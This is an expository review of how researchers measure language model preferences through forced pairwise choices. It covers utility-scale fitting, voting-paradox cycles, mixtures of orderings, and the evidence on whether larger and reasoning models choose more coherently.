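# Inconsistent preferences in language models: noise or several context-dependent orderings

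## Pairwise choices, orderings and the rival explanations

Researchers who want to know what a large language model prefers usually have it choose between two options. They do this for many pairs, many times per pair, and try to infer a ranking from the answers. Sometimes no ranking fits. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, gives conflicting answers about a runaway car that must hit one of two people. It chooses to sacrifice the male athlete rather than the male executive, and the male executive rather than the old woman. But it also chooses, by a wide margin, to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No ranking of the three agrees with all of these choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), who report this example in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, think that several consistent rankings inside one model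 can produce such conflicts. Most earlier work attributed them to random error around a single ranking.

"Preference" here means a pattern in choices, whether or not the model experiences or desires anything. In the car case, the "preferred" person is the one who dies, which is the opposite of the word's everyday meaning.

### Asking a model to choose

The usual method is forced pairwise choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the model two at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". Chawla and colleagues used sets of 50 items (jokes, pedestrians, cities, isotopes), giving 1,225 pairs per set. They presented each pair in four wordings and both orders,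 with random letters as labels, and repeated every version several times. They discarded replies that named neither option.

A model forced to choose between two items cannot answer that it has no preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, make this criticism of experiments on people, and it applies to models too. Suppose a chooser is indifferent among three items and tosses a coin each time, and we take the majority of an odd number of repeats for each of the three pairs. The eight possible patterns of majorities are equally likely and two of them are circular, so pure indifference produces a circle a quarter of the time. More repeats do not change that rate, but they do shrink the margins, which is one reason to look at the size of a majority as well as its direction.

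Why would the same model answer the same question differently at all? A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw can stray from the top score. At temperature zero the procedure always takes the highest-scoring token, and an identical prompt should in principle get an identical answer. Above zero, lower-scoring tokens get a chance too. If the reply is a single letter, and only A and B are in play with scores s(A) and s(B), then at temperature T

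P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))/T)).

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) identifies this rule with the conditional logit, a model of noisy choice that economists have used since McFadden's work of 1972. The formula allows an item's score to differ from one rival to another, because s(A) is the score of the letter A given the whole prompt, including both options. The rule therefore does not imply that a language model has a single scale of value plus noise. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer add another source of variation, because they sample every word of the reasoning and early wording may change the final letter.

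The natural way to record repeated answers is therefore the win probability p(A,B), the share of answers that choose A over B. If the model picks A in 14 of 20 answers, p(A,B) is 0.7 and p(B,A) is 0.3. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, proposed counting A as preferred to B when this share is above one half. A cycle then occurs when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Orderings and utility

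An ordering is a ranking that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two items, it places one above the other. (Theories of choice usually allow ties as well, but forced choice does not.) Transitive means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Forced choice guarantees completeness for every pair asked about, but the answers can still violate transitivity. Five items make ten pairs, which can be answered in 1,024 ways, and only 120 of those agree with an ordering.

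A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many items can always be written as a utility function, which gives each item a number so that preferred items have higher numbers. One way to do this is to use the number of other items that each item beats. If A beats B, then by transitivity A also beats everything that B beats, so counting B itself, A's number is higher. This method fails for the three people in front of the car, because each of them beats exactly one other and all three get the number 1. No other assignment would work either, because the athlete's number would have to be higher than the executive's, the executive's higher than the old woman's, and the old woman's higher than the athlete's.

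Such numbers show only the order of the items. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ordering as 100, 2 and 1. To measure how much more one item is preferred than another, researchers need more information than the ranking, and for language models they mostly get it from the win probabilities.

Regenwetter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inconsistency. A chooser's answers may vary from one occasion to the next, or the preferences behind them may fail to form an ordering. Variable answers are easy to observe, but they don't by themselves show the second kind of inconsistency. That takes a further argument, and which argument works depends on what causes the variation.

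### Five explanations

The simplest account is one ordering plus random error. A kitchen scale with a random error of a few grams never puts an apple above a melon, but it fairly often misorders two apples of nearly equal weight. Mazeika and colleagues model a language model's utility for each outcome as varying randomly from one choice to the next, and they attribute the remaining inconsistencies to this variation. Any model that treats choices as one ordering plus error is a single-ordering model. In the standard ones, reversals occur mostly between items with similar utilities, and cycles in the majority choices disappear as the comparisons are repeated, except where items are truly tied.

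In a mixture of orderings, each answer follows one of several orderings, drawn with fixed weights that do not depend on the pair asked about. For example, a telephone helpline might have three advisers who each rank the same three holiday destinations in a different, fixed order, and a caller gets whoever is free. The advice on each call fits one ranking, but the log of a hundred calls looks inconsistent. Chawla and colleagues favour this account for language models. They reason that the training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and that later training adds feedback from many annotators who may judge by different standards, so the finished model could retain a range of outlooks. They claim only that the choices look as if they came from such orderings, and leave the mechanism open.

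Sometimes an observable context determines which ordering applies. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who meets an academic adviser on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and each time offers the adviser a choice of two meeting places. Over the weeks, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. The adviser always takes the place nearer to that day's classroom, which changes with the day, but the student doesn't realise this and suspects irrationality. Regenwetter and colleagues use the story to illustrate a mixture, which it is for a student who never notes the day, but anyone who knows the day can predict the choice. For a language model, the task might play the same role as the day. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain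 Multitudes*, found that models rank countries differently when the choice is part of writing a news article than when it is part of writing a Reddit post.

In other cases the pair itself cues the ordering. Tversky describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. The employer therefore counts one candidate as brighter only if the gap exceeds three points, and otherwise takes the more experienced one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, put numbers to a case of this kind:

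- Candidate X has an IQ of 115 and seven years of experience.
- Candidate Y has an IQ of 117 and three years.
- Candidate Z has an IQ of 120 and none.

The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z on experience, but Z to X on intelligence, because only Z and X differ enough in intelligence for it to count. The employer will give the same three answers every time, so repeating the questions won't remove the cycle. An experimenter also cannot hold the context fixed while changing the pair, as one could with the adviser's classroom, because the pair is the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has a version with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, in which a different colour of ball decides each comparison.

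The same sort of explanation could apply to the runaway car. Perhaps profession decides between the athlete and the executive, sex between the executive and the old woman, and age between the old woman and the athlete. This fits the choices, but it is a guess, and such explanations are easy to invent after the fact. The account is useful only if someone names the cues in advance and uses them to predict new cycles.

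Finally, the model may have no ordering at all. When people are asked which of two hand shapes wins at rock-paper-scissors, the correct answers form a cycle. These answers don't come from any ranking of the three shapes, because the merit of each shape depends on what it is up against. Bar-Hillel and Margalit call such choices intrinsically comparative. A language model could also lack an ordering for a simpler reason, such as always choosing whichever option comes first in the prompt. If each pair were presented equally often in both orders, every win probability would then be one half, and the model would appear perfectly indifferent.

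These accounts can both be true. The model that Chawla and colleagues fit has several orderings, with some random choice within each. A chooser whose ordering depends on the task may still make mistakes.

### How consistent orderings average into a cycle

The adviser's choices are an example of an old result about voting. Suppose three orderings have equal weight: ABC (A first, then B, then C), BCA and CAB. Each answer follows one of them without error.

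| Ordering | Weight | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1/3 | A | B | A |
| BCA | 1/3 | B | B | C |
| CAB | 1/3 | A | C | C |
| Share of answers | | A: 2/3 | B: 2/3 | C: 2/3 |

Each row is a consistent ranking, and every answer came from one of these rankings. In the bottom line, however, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, so an analyst who sees only that line would wrongly say that the chooser is confused.

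The cycle does not require equal weights. B beats A only in the ordering BCA, so A wins that pair as long as BCA has less than half the weight. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs and orderings, so the cycle persists whenever all three weights are below one half. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, for example, A beats B in 65% of answers, B beats C in 75% and C beats A in 60%. Two error-free orderings cannot produce a cycle of majorities, because the one with the greater weight wins every pair on which they disagree, so the majorities match that ordering.

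Ramon Llull noticed in the thirteenth century, in his writings on church elections, that votes could form cycles like this. The Marquis de Condorcet formally stated what is now called the Condorcet paradox in 1785. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that simple majority voting among people with transitive preferences can produce any pattern of group preference. A list of which option a language model picks more often in each pair can therefore never rule out a mixture of orderings, even if the list contains cycles. Only the sizes of the win probabilities can do that, by violating inequalities that every mixture must satisfy.

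May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied the paradox to individuals, with criteria in place of voters. In the experiment, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit recount it, 62 college students chose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off; another was intelligent, very good looking and poor; the third was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Each beats one rival on two of the three criteria, as in the table. Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, all in the direction that a majority vote of the criteria predicts. If the direction were random, all seventeen would agree about once in 65,000 tries. The other 45 students ranked the candidates without a cycle, 21 of them by intelligence alone. May drew the strong conclusion that utility theory cannot reflect many people's economic preferences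 even approximately.

May's students differ slightly from a mixture of orderings. In a mixture, each answer follows a single ordering, and the cycle appears only when many answers are combined. On May's reading, each answer goes to the option that wins on most criteria, so one round of three questions is enough to produce the cycle. This makes the students more like Tversky's employer. Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" whose weighted aggregate produces each answer, which resembles May's account. But in the model they fit to the data, each answer follows one ordering drawn at random, as in a mixture.

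If a model has one ordering and makes errors, a utility scale measured in one setting has a fair chance of predicting its choices in another, and averaging more answers makes the scale more accurate. If the ordering changes with the task, the scale may hold only for the setting where it was measured. Trhlik and colleagues warn that safety guarantees obtained under one framing give limited assurance in another. Averaging may also mislead in this case, because each answer a user gets comes from one ordering, and the average over a thousand answers may describe a ranking that matches none of them. Even if a model's preferences are stable, it may not act on them, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) urges researchers to test whether it does instead of assuming so.

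## How one utility scale is fitted to a model's choices

The evidence that a language model has a single ordering comes mostly from fitted scales. Researchers ask the model to choose between pairs of items, fit a number to each item, and check how well the numbers predict choices left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues did this for 23 models in February 2025, and several later papers use their method.

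### Collecting the answers

The 500 outcomes differ enormously in importance. They include receiving a kayak, receiving $10, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, Japan granting citizenship to some AIs, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.

The prompt introduces the question with the sentence "The following two options describe observations about the state of the world." This wording doesn't imply that choosing one outcome prevents the other, so the question is closer to asking which news the model would rather hear than which outcome it would bring about. The answer can also depend on what the model already believes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give a low utility to the observation that cancer has been cured if it thinks this has already happened.

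They ask the model to choose between each pair of options twenty times at temperature 1, ten times in each order. If the model always answers "A", it picks each option ten times, and they treat this as indifference.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them twenty times would take about 2.5 million prompts per model. Mazeika and colleagues ask about only 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total, and choose them adaptively:

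1. They start with a random set of pairs in which each outcome meets two others, and fit a first rough scale.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they look for those whose fitted utilities are close (the lowest 10% of gaps) and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far (the lowest 20%).
3. They draw up to 500 of these pairs, relaxing the limits or adding random pairs if there are too few.
4. They put the new pairs to the model, refit the scale and go back to step 2.

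Asking the model to choose between two outcomes that look about equal on the current scale is more informative than asking about the kayak and the asteroid, where the answer is easy to guess. For the same number of questions, choosing pairs this way gave more accurate utilities than choosing them at random.

### The Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry formulas

In a Thurstonian model, each item's utility is a normal random variable, drawn afresh at each choice. Item x has a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). To choose between x and y, the chooser draws one value for each, independently, and picks the item with the higher value. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability that x wins is therefore

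p(x,y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score s and has no separate term for noise:

p(x,y) = e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^s(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), an acoustics paper, presents the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models as the probit and logistic versions of one approach. The Bradley–Terry formula can be written in the same form as the rule for sampling a single letter, but it requires an item to keep the same score whatever it is compared with, which limits the patterns of choices it can describe.

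Suppose three items have means of 1, 0.4 and 0, and every standard deviation is 0.5. The denominator is then √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.707, for every pair.

| Pair | Gap in means | Gap ÷ 0.707 | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B over C | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| A over C | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.92 |

Bradley–Terry gives almost the same answer. If we choose scores that match the first two rows, the odds are about 4 to 1 for A over B and 2.5 to 1 for B over C. Odds multiply along the scale, so A should beat C at about 10 to 1, a win probability of 0.91. It would take a lot of data to tell 0.91 from 0.92. More importantly, in both cases we can calculate how often A should beat C from how often A beats B and B beats C.

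Letting each item have its own variance relaxes this. If B's standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 2, A beats B only 61% of the time and B beats C only 58% of the time, but A still beats C 92% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each of 500 outcomes, which makes 1,000 parameters. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also uses 500 items but fixes every standard deviation at 1, so its items can differ only in their means. The units are arbitrary because adding a constant to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, changes no win probability.

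The usual way to find the parameters is maximum likelihood, which means searching for the values that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose the model chose x over y in 16 of 20 answers. If a candidate scale gives x a win probability of p, this pair contributes

16 ln p + 4 ln(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood. That expression is highest at p = 0.8, so this pair alone would push the scale towards 0.8. But each outcome appears in about 36 of the 8,965 pairs, and its mean and variance have to serve for all of them. The algorithm adds up the contributions and adjusts the parameters until the total stops rising. If the answers really come from one scale with independent noise, a single set of parameters can suit all the pairs fairly well.

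### What the fit treats as noise

In the Thurstonian formula, inconsistency in the answers is either absorbed into an item's variance or left as prediction error. The analyst is likely to call it noise in both cases. Some of it will be noise, because the software samples each reply at random. But if the wording of the prompt affects the answer, or if the language model switches between orderings, the resulting variation is also counted as variance or error. A good fit therefore can't show that the leftover variation is random, because the method assumes it is.

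Suppose a model's answers follow one of two orderings, each half the time, without any errors. The orderings agree on how to rank 499 outcomes, but one puts Japanese citizenship for AIs above all of them and the other puts it below all of them. The citizenship outcome will then win half of its comparisons against every other outcome. A Thurstonian model can reproduce this almost perfectly by giving the outcome a mean near the middle of the scale and a very large variance. Someone reading the fitted scale would wrongly conclude that the model has no settled view on AI citizenship, when both orderings rank it at an extreme.

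This would be harder to miss with one fixed variance for all items, as in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. A middling mean would then imply that the model nearly always chooses AI citizenship over the asteroid and nearly always chooses the most popular outcomes over AI citizenship. Both predictions would be badly wrong, and the errors would all involve the same item. I think item-specific variances involve a trade-off, because they improve the fit partly by hiding the kind of misfit that would make a researcher suspect a second ordering.

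The voting-paradox cycle, with its two-thirds majorities, gives a similar result. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three items the same score and predicts one half for every pair. A Thurstonian model can fit slightly better by giving one item, say C, a huge variance. It can then match A's two-thirds majority over B, but it predicts about one half for both of C's comparisons. Giving the huge variance to A or B would work equally well, so the choice of which item appears noisy is arbitrary.

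*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states more generally that when choosers come in several types, each with its own Thurstonian scale, the overall win probabilities are averages of the types' win probabilities and need not be Thurstonian themselves. A single scale is then the wrong model, though it may still fit well, as in the citizenship example.

### High accuracy with disordered neighbours

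Mazeika and colleagues test a scale on randomly chosen pairs of outcomes that they held out of the fitting. For each pair, they count the outcome the model chose more often as the winner, then check whether it also has the higher fitted utility. It did in 92.0% of pairs for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A scale fitted to simulated random choices scored 50.3%.

They also measured average confidence, the mean size of the majority across pairs. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random chooser, close to the average of about 59% expected from twenty tosses of a fair coin. These results show that GPT-4o was not choosing at random on every pair. Utility scales fit newer models at least as well, though on narrower lists. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted scales for seven models in four domains, such as policies and lives saved in different countries, and found a mean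 held-out accuracy of 94.4%, with no fit below 88.9%.

A score of 92% may imply less order than it seems to, because most random pairs from such a varied list are easy. Suppose a chooser sorts the 500 outcomes into six equal tiers, from wonderful to terrible, and always prefers the higher tier but follows no ordering within a tier. About 16.5% of random pairs fall within a single tier, and a fitted scale would get half of those right by chance, so its overall accuracy would be about 92%, the same as GPT-4o's. With ten tiers, it would be 95%.

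Checking random triples for cycles wouldn't reveal the problem either. A cycle could occur only if all three outcomes came from the same tier, which happens in about 2.7% of triples when there are six tiers. If the choices within tiers are random, a quarter of those triples would be cyclic, or about 0.7% of all triples.

GPT-4o's preferences may not be like that. Its errors could be spread in many other ways, and a model with one true ordering and some noise would also make most of its errors on close pairs. These cases can't be distinguished by the headline accuracy alone. The adaptive procedure collects close comparisons for the fitting, whereas the random test pairs are mostly distant ones. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with small and large gaps in utility would help.

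*Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies a statement along a ladder of tiers and compares each tier with the same fixed statement. A coherent model should never choose a higher tier less often than a lower one. A model's choices can follow the ladder closely enough overall to give a high R² (a standard measure of fit) and still contain many reversals between adjacent tiers. The paper therefore uses strict order as its main measure of coherence, and tests separately whether the tier helps predict new choices.

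Hard labels also discard the size of each majority. If the scale predicts that x wins 92% of the time and x actually wins 55%, the prediction counts as correct. This matters because only the sizes of the majorities can rule out a mixture of orderings.

### Does the scale predict anything new?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* have objected that one can always find numbers that reproduce a fixed set of consistent stated preferences, so the numbers may only summarize the model's answers. On this view, the same numbers should be tested on how well they predict what the model does in new cases, especially cases that don't look like a questionnaire.

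The test on held-out pairs addresses part of this objection. The random chooser shows that one can't fit a predictive scale to just any set of answers, and the test pairs were new. But they involved the same 500 outcomes and the same question as the pairs used to fit the scale.

Lotteries are a harder test because they check the distances on the scale as well as the order. Mazeika and colleagues added items such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, and had the models compare these with other outcomes in the usual way. If a model satisfies the expected utility property, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. For example, if the fitted utility is −1 for $0 and 0 for $100, the lottery's utility should be −0.5. The ordering alone would only place it somewhere between −1 and 0.

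Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes in more capable models. They found the same for uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with the average utility of individual candidates winning. The fitting doesn't guarantee this result, because the distances between Thurstonian means come from how often the model reverses its choices, which needn't have anything to do with how it treats risk. The result is therefore decent evidence that the distances mean something, although the answers still come from the same forced-choice question.

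Some of the paper's most striking claims depend on these distances. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of saving N people from country X as a·ln(N) + b, with a separate a and b for each country, and then find the numbers of people at which two countries' utilities are equal. From this they conclude that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such ratios sensitive to small errors. If saving ten times as many people adds only half a unit of utility, a gap of half a unit between two countries becomes an exchange rate of ten to one.

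Their other reply to the objection concerns free-form choices. They asked models open questions, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. They then checked whether the model's answer had the highest utility among the possible answers, on the scale fitted to its pairwise choices. For the largest models, it did in over 60% of cases.

Even a perfect Thurstonian chooser would often fail to pick the item with the highest average utility, because its utilities vary from one choice to the next. In the three-item example above, A would have the highest draw only about 77% of the time, and a longer list of similar paintings would lower that figure. These failures are therefore consistent with a single scale. But they would also occur if an open question sometimes led the model to use a different ordering, and the 60% figure doesn't distinguish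 between the two explanations.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models write better when an outcome they prefer is at stake. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or bottom third of that model's fitted ranking. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

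The models could write better when prompted to make a strong effort, and those entries beat the ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. Offering to fund something harmful also made the work worse than offering nothing. The fitted scales predicted new pairwise choices very well but did not predict the quality of the writing. This counts against reading the scale as a set of goals that the model works towards. It is much weaker evidence about how many orderings a model has, since a model could rank outcomes in one stable way and still write equally well whatever prize was offered.

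## Whether larger and reasoning models are more coherent

A utility scale fits some language models much better than others. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, 18 with open weights and five proprietary, and found that the more capable ones answered more consistently. They concluded that coherent preferences emerge as models grow. But they ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the trend is in capability, which depends on more than size.

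Larger models were more decisive, with bigger average majorities, and the fitted scale predicted their held-out choices more accurately. Cycles were also rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triads (sets of three outcomes) in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a rough sign of completeness, but they acknowledge that a model could be decisive on every question and still have randomly arranged preferences.

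The utilities of more capable models also match expected utility more closely. For uncertain events with no stated odds, the correlation between MMLU scores and the size of the mismatch was −0.68. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. In more capable models, the utilities of the starting situations came closer to what the endings and the odds imply. The match broke down when the researchers made the odds unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

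### What a falling cycle rate means

Suppose we draw one answer for each of the three pairs in a triad. The answers can form a cycle in either direction, so its probability is

P(cycle) = p(A,B) · p(B,C) · p(C,A) + p(B,A) · p(C,B) · p(A,C).

For coin flips, the formula gives the same 25% as before. The three-item Thurstonian chooser from the earlier example has a perfect ordering, with win probabilities of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.92, but the formula still gives 0.80 × 0.71 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.29 × 0.92, or about 10%.

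If all three majorities agree with an ordering and each has size c, the formula reduces to c(1 − c). That is 24% when c is 0.6, 9% when it is 0.9 and 1% when it is 0.99. A model could therefore go from looking almost random to having hardly any cycles just by answering less noisily, while keeping the same ordering.

Decisiveness alone doesn't produce a low cycle rate. If the direction of each majority is random, the rate averages 25%, however large the majorities are. So the low rate in the largest models shows that they have something close to an ordering on most triads. But the fall in the rate from small models to large ones could come from less noise, a clearer ordering, or both.

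The cycle rate also depends on how researchers count cycles. If they took the majority of 20 answers for each pair before looking for cycles, the chooser with the 10% rate would show a cycle in far fewer than one triad in a thousand. Cycle rates from different papers are comparable only if the researchers used the same counting method.

### Better preferences or better measurement?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* have suggested that larger models seem more coherent only because their preferences are easier to measure. On this reading, even a small model represents the preferences of the assistant character it plays, but the questionnaire works badly on small models and produces mostly noise.

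Defenders of the paper reply that the trend also appears inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. The probes were more accurate in larger models, and in large models they did nearly as well as the ordinary fitted scale. The critics answer that larger models offer more possible probes to choose from, since the reported figure is for the best layer. They add that, to support the defenders' case, the probes would have to improve faster for utilities than for other things. The defenders see no reason to expect that, because larger models represent everything better.

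That last reply seems to weaken the evidence from probes, because if larger models represent everything better, better probes don't show that preferences in particular have become more coherent. The researchers also trained the probes on each model's own answers, so noisy answers from a small model would make its probes worse regardless of what it represents internally.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* has data that help distinguish noise from several context-dependent orderings, though the paper doesn't use them that way. The researchers had twelve models, all without reasoning, choose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. For the seven open-weight models, they read the scores of the letters A and B directly instead of sampling answers, and averaged out the effect of option order. This shows which portfolio a model favours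 even when its sampled answers would be split almost evenly.

The transitivity test took triads in which the first two comparisons pointed the same way and checked whether the third agreed. A random chooser would score 50%. Another analysis estimated how strongly each model's log-odds respond to a difference in utility, measured in percentage points of expected return.

| Smaller and larger model | Log-odds per point of utility | Transitivity score |
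|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 0.039, 0.162 | 99.4%, 100% |
| Qwen 3 8B, 14B | 0.311, 0.632 | 95.7%, 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.249, 1.482 | 98.6%, 96.8% |

In each row, the larger model is two to six times as decisive, but the smaller one is already almost perfectly transitive. This is clearest for Llama 3.1 8B, whose underlying scores rank the portfolios consistently even though its sampled answers would often conflict. Given two portfolios five points apart, those answers would split about 55 to 45. In a triad with two such gaps, they would form a cycle about 24% of the time, nearly the rate for coin flips.

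The critics therefore appear to be right that the small models have an ordering over portfolios that sampling would have hidden. It is less clear whether the same holds for the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. Each portfolio has only two numbers, so a simple rule is enough to rank portfolios. A small model might have no comparable rule for ranking a kayak against a change in interest rates.

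### The ladder experiment

A harder test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to improved versions of the same outcome. *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026) turns outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into ladders of seven steps that differ in one property. In one example, the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", is in the middle. The bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top step is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt.

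Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 audited 146. The researchers kept the 100 that passed three checks. One check required GPT-5.5 to put all seven shuffled steps in the intended order. Another tested whether each step was a clean improvement in the chosen property, but it was more lenient because ladders with inconclusive results stayed eligible. Only nine of the 146 passed it outright, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers acknowledge that some adjacent steps may therefore be hard to tell apart.

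The researchers then tested 16 model configurations. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher step 97.3% of the time. The models also compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, with 20 trials per pair. For each ladder and alternative, this gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step, which passes if it never falls as the steps get higher. On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed. For example, when the alternative was saving one alligator from death, the win rate of GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open-weight model from Z.AI, fell twice going up the happiness ladder, the second time at the last step.

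Such reversals would count against a mixture of orderings as well as a single ordering. Suppose a model always prefers step 7 to step 6 in direct comparisons. If it follows a mixture of orderings, every ordering in the mixture must rank step 7 higher. Any ordering that puts step 6 above the alligator also puts step 7 above it, so step 7 must beat the alligator at least as often as step 6 does. A mixture can't produce a real reversal here, so a real reversal would suggest that the particular pair, or the wording of the options, changes how the model values them.

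### How strict the test is

With 20 independent answers per pair, a coherent but noisy chooser would often fail this test. The paper's example of a coherent curve has win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If those were a chooser's true probabilities, sampling error alone would produce at least one dip, and so a failure, about 60% of the time. The failure rate would range from zero for a chooser who always rejected the whole ladder to 99.8% for one who was indifferent at every step.

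The researchers ran all trials at temperature 0, so the 20 trials are mostly ten copies each of two answers, one for each option order. Without other sources of randomness, the win rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a curve depends on 14 different answers instead of 140. A dip is then a real feature of the model's answers, not sampling noise. It could still be minor, because every step has its own wording and an odd phrase might tip a close comparison.

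A few such slips are enough to produce the headline result. Suppose a model prefers the alternative to every step of a ladder but occasionally slips, with each slip independent of the others. A slip anywhere in the first six steps will nearly always break the curve, so the model has to get 12 answers right. If it slips 2.7% of the time, the average error rate for comparisons within ladders, about 72% of its curves will pass. A slip rate a little over 4% would lower this to 59.5%.

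The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% arises partly because the first figure counts single answers, while the second requires a whole set to be right. The paper also reports that a model made no errors within a ladder in 817 of 1,500 cases, or 54%. By that standard, models did no better at comparing the steps directly than at comparing them with outside alternatives.

The paper's less strict measures show much more order. One fits the closest steadily rising or steadily falling curve to the seven win rates, and that curve explains 93% of the variation on average. Another, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, finds a significant upward trend in 77.2% of curves. This test probably overstates the significance because it treats the 20 trials as independent, and at temperature 0 they mostly aren't.

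The held-out test is better designed. For each ladder, the researchers fit a formula that predicts the model's choices from the step number and the identity of the alternative, using 80% of the comparisons, and test it on the rest. All 20 trials of a comparison stay on the same side of the split, so the test contains no repeats of comparisons used for fitting. They measure success by AUC, the probability that the formula gives a higher score to a trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome than to one in which it didn't. The mean AUC was 0.918, compared with 0.664 when they shuffled the step numbers, and 95.1% of ladders passed the test. The models respond to the steps in a way that predicts new comparisons, although they don't order the steps exactly.

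### Size and reasoning on the ladders

The GPT-5.4 family is the most useful comparison because the researchers tested three sizes with and without written reasoning. Each cell of the table shows the figure without reasoning first, then the figure with it.

| Measure | Nano | Mini | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves that never fall | 25.3%, 58.2% | 54.1%, 74.3% | 41.3%, 58.6% |
| Ladders without an internal error | 24%, 64% | 56%, 79% | 70%, 85% |
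| Held-out AUC | 0.854, 0.943 | 0.933, 0.954 | 0.913, 0.939 |
| Curves with a significant upward trend | 86.1%, 76.8% | 82.3%, 70.0% | 77.2%, 66.3% |

On the paper's main measure, the mid-sized model is the most coherent in both modes, and the researchers conclude that coherence doesn't simply increase with size. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. Other results also count against a simple effect of size. Ministral 3B and Llama 3.1 8B passed on about 58% and 60% of curves, well ahead of GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning.

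But in the second row, where models compare the steps of a ladder directly, the share of perfect ladders rises with every increase in size, in both modes. Larger models are better at recognizing that one version of an outcome is better than another, though they don't reliably keep that order when comparing those versions with something else.

Reasoning improved the main measure in five of the six models tested with and without it. The gains were between 17 and 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family, but only about four for Opus 4.6 and two for Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model from Nvidia. GLM-4.5 Hybrid fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Reasoning models in general can't be expected to gain as much as the GPT-5.4 family.

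The last row suggests another reason for caution, because reasoning makes significant upward trends less common in the GPT-5.4 family even as more curves pass the main test. A flat curve passes that test but doesn't show that the model distinguishes between the steps. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves have a significant trend, so at least 22% pass with no detectable response to the ladder. This isn't incoherent, since saving a life might reasonably beat every grade of brief happiness, but such curves don't test coherence. A fairer comparison would leave out the flat curves and count reversals among the rest.

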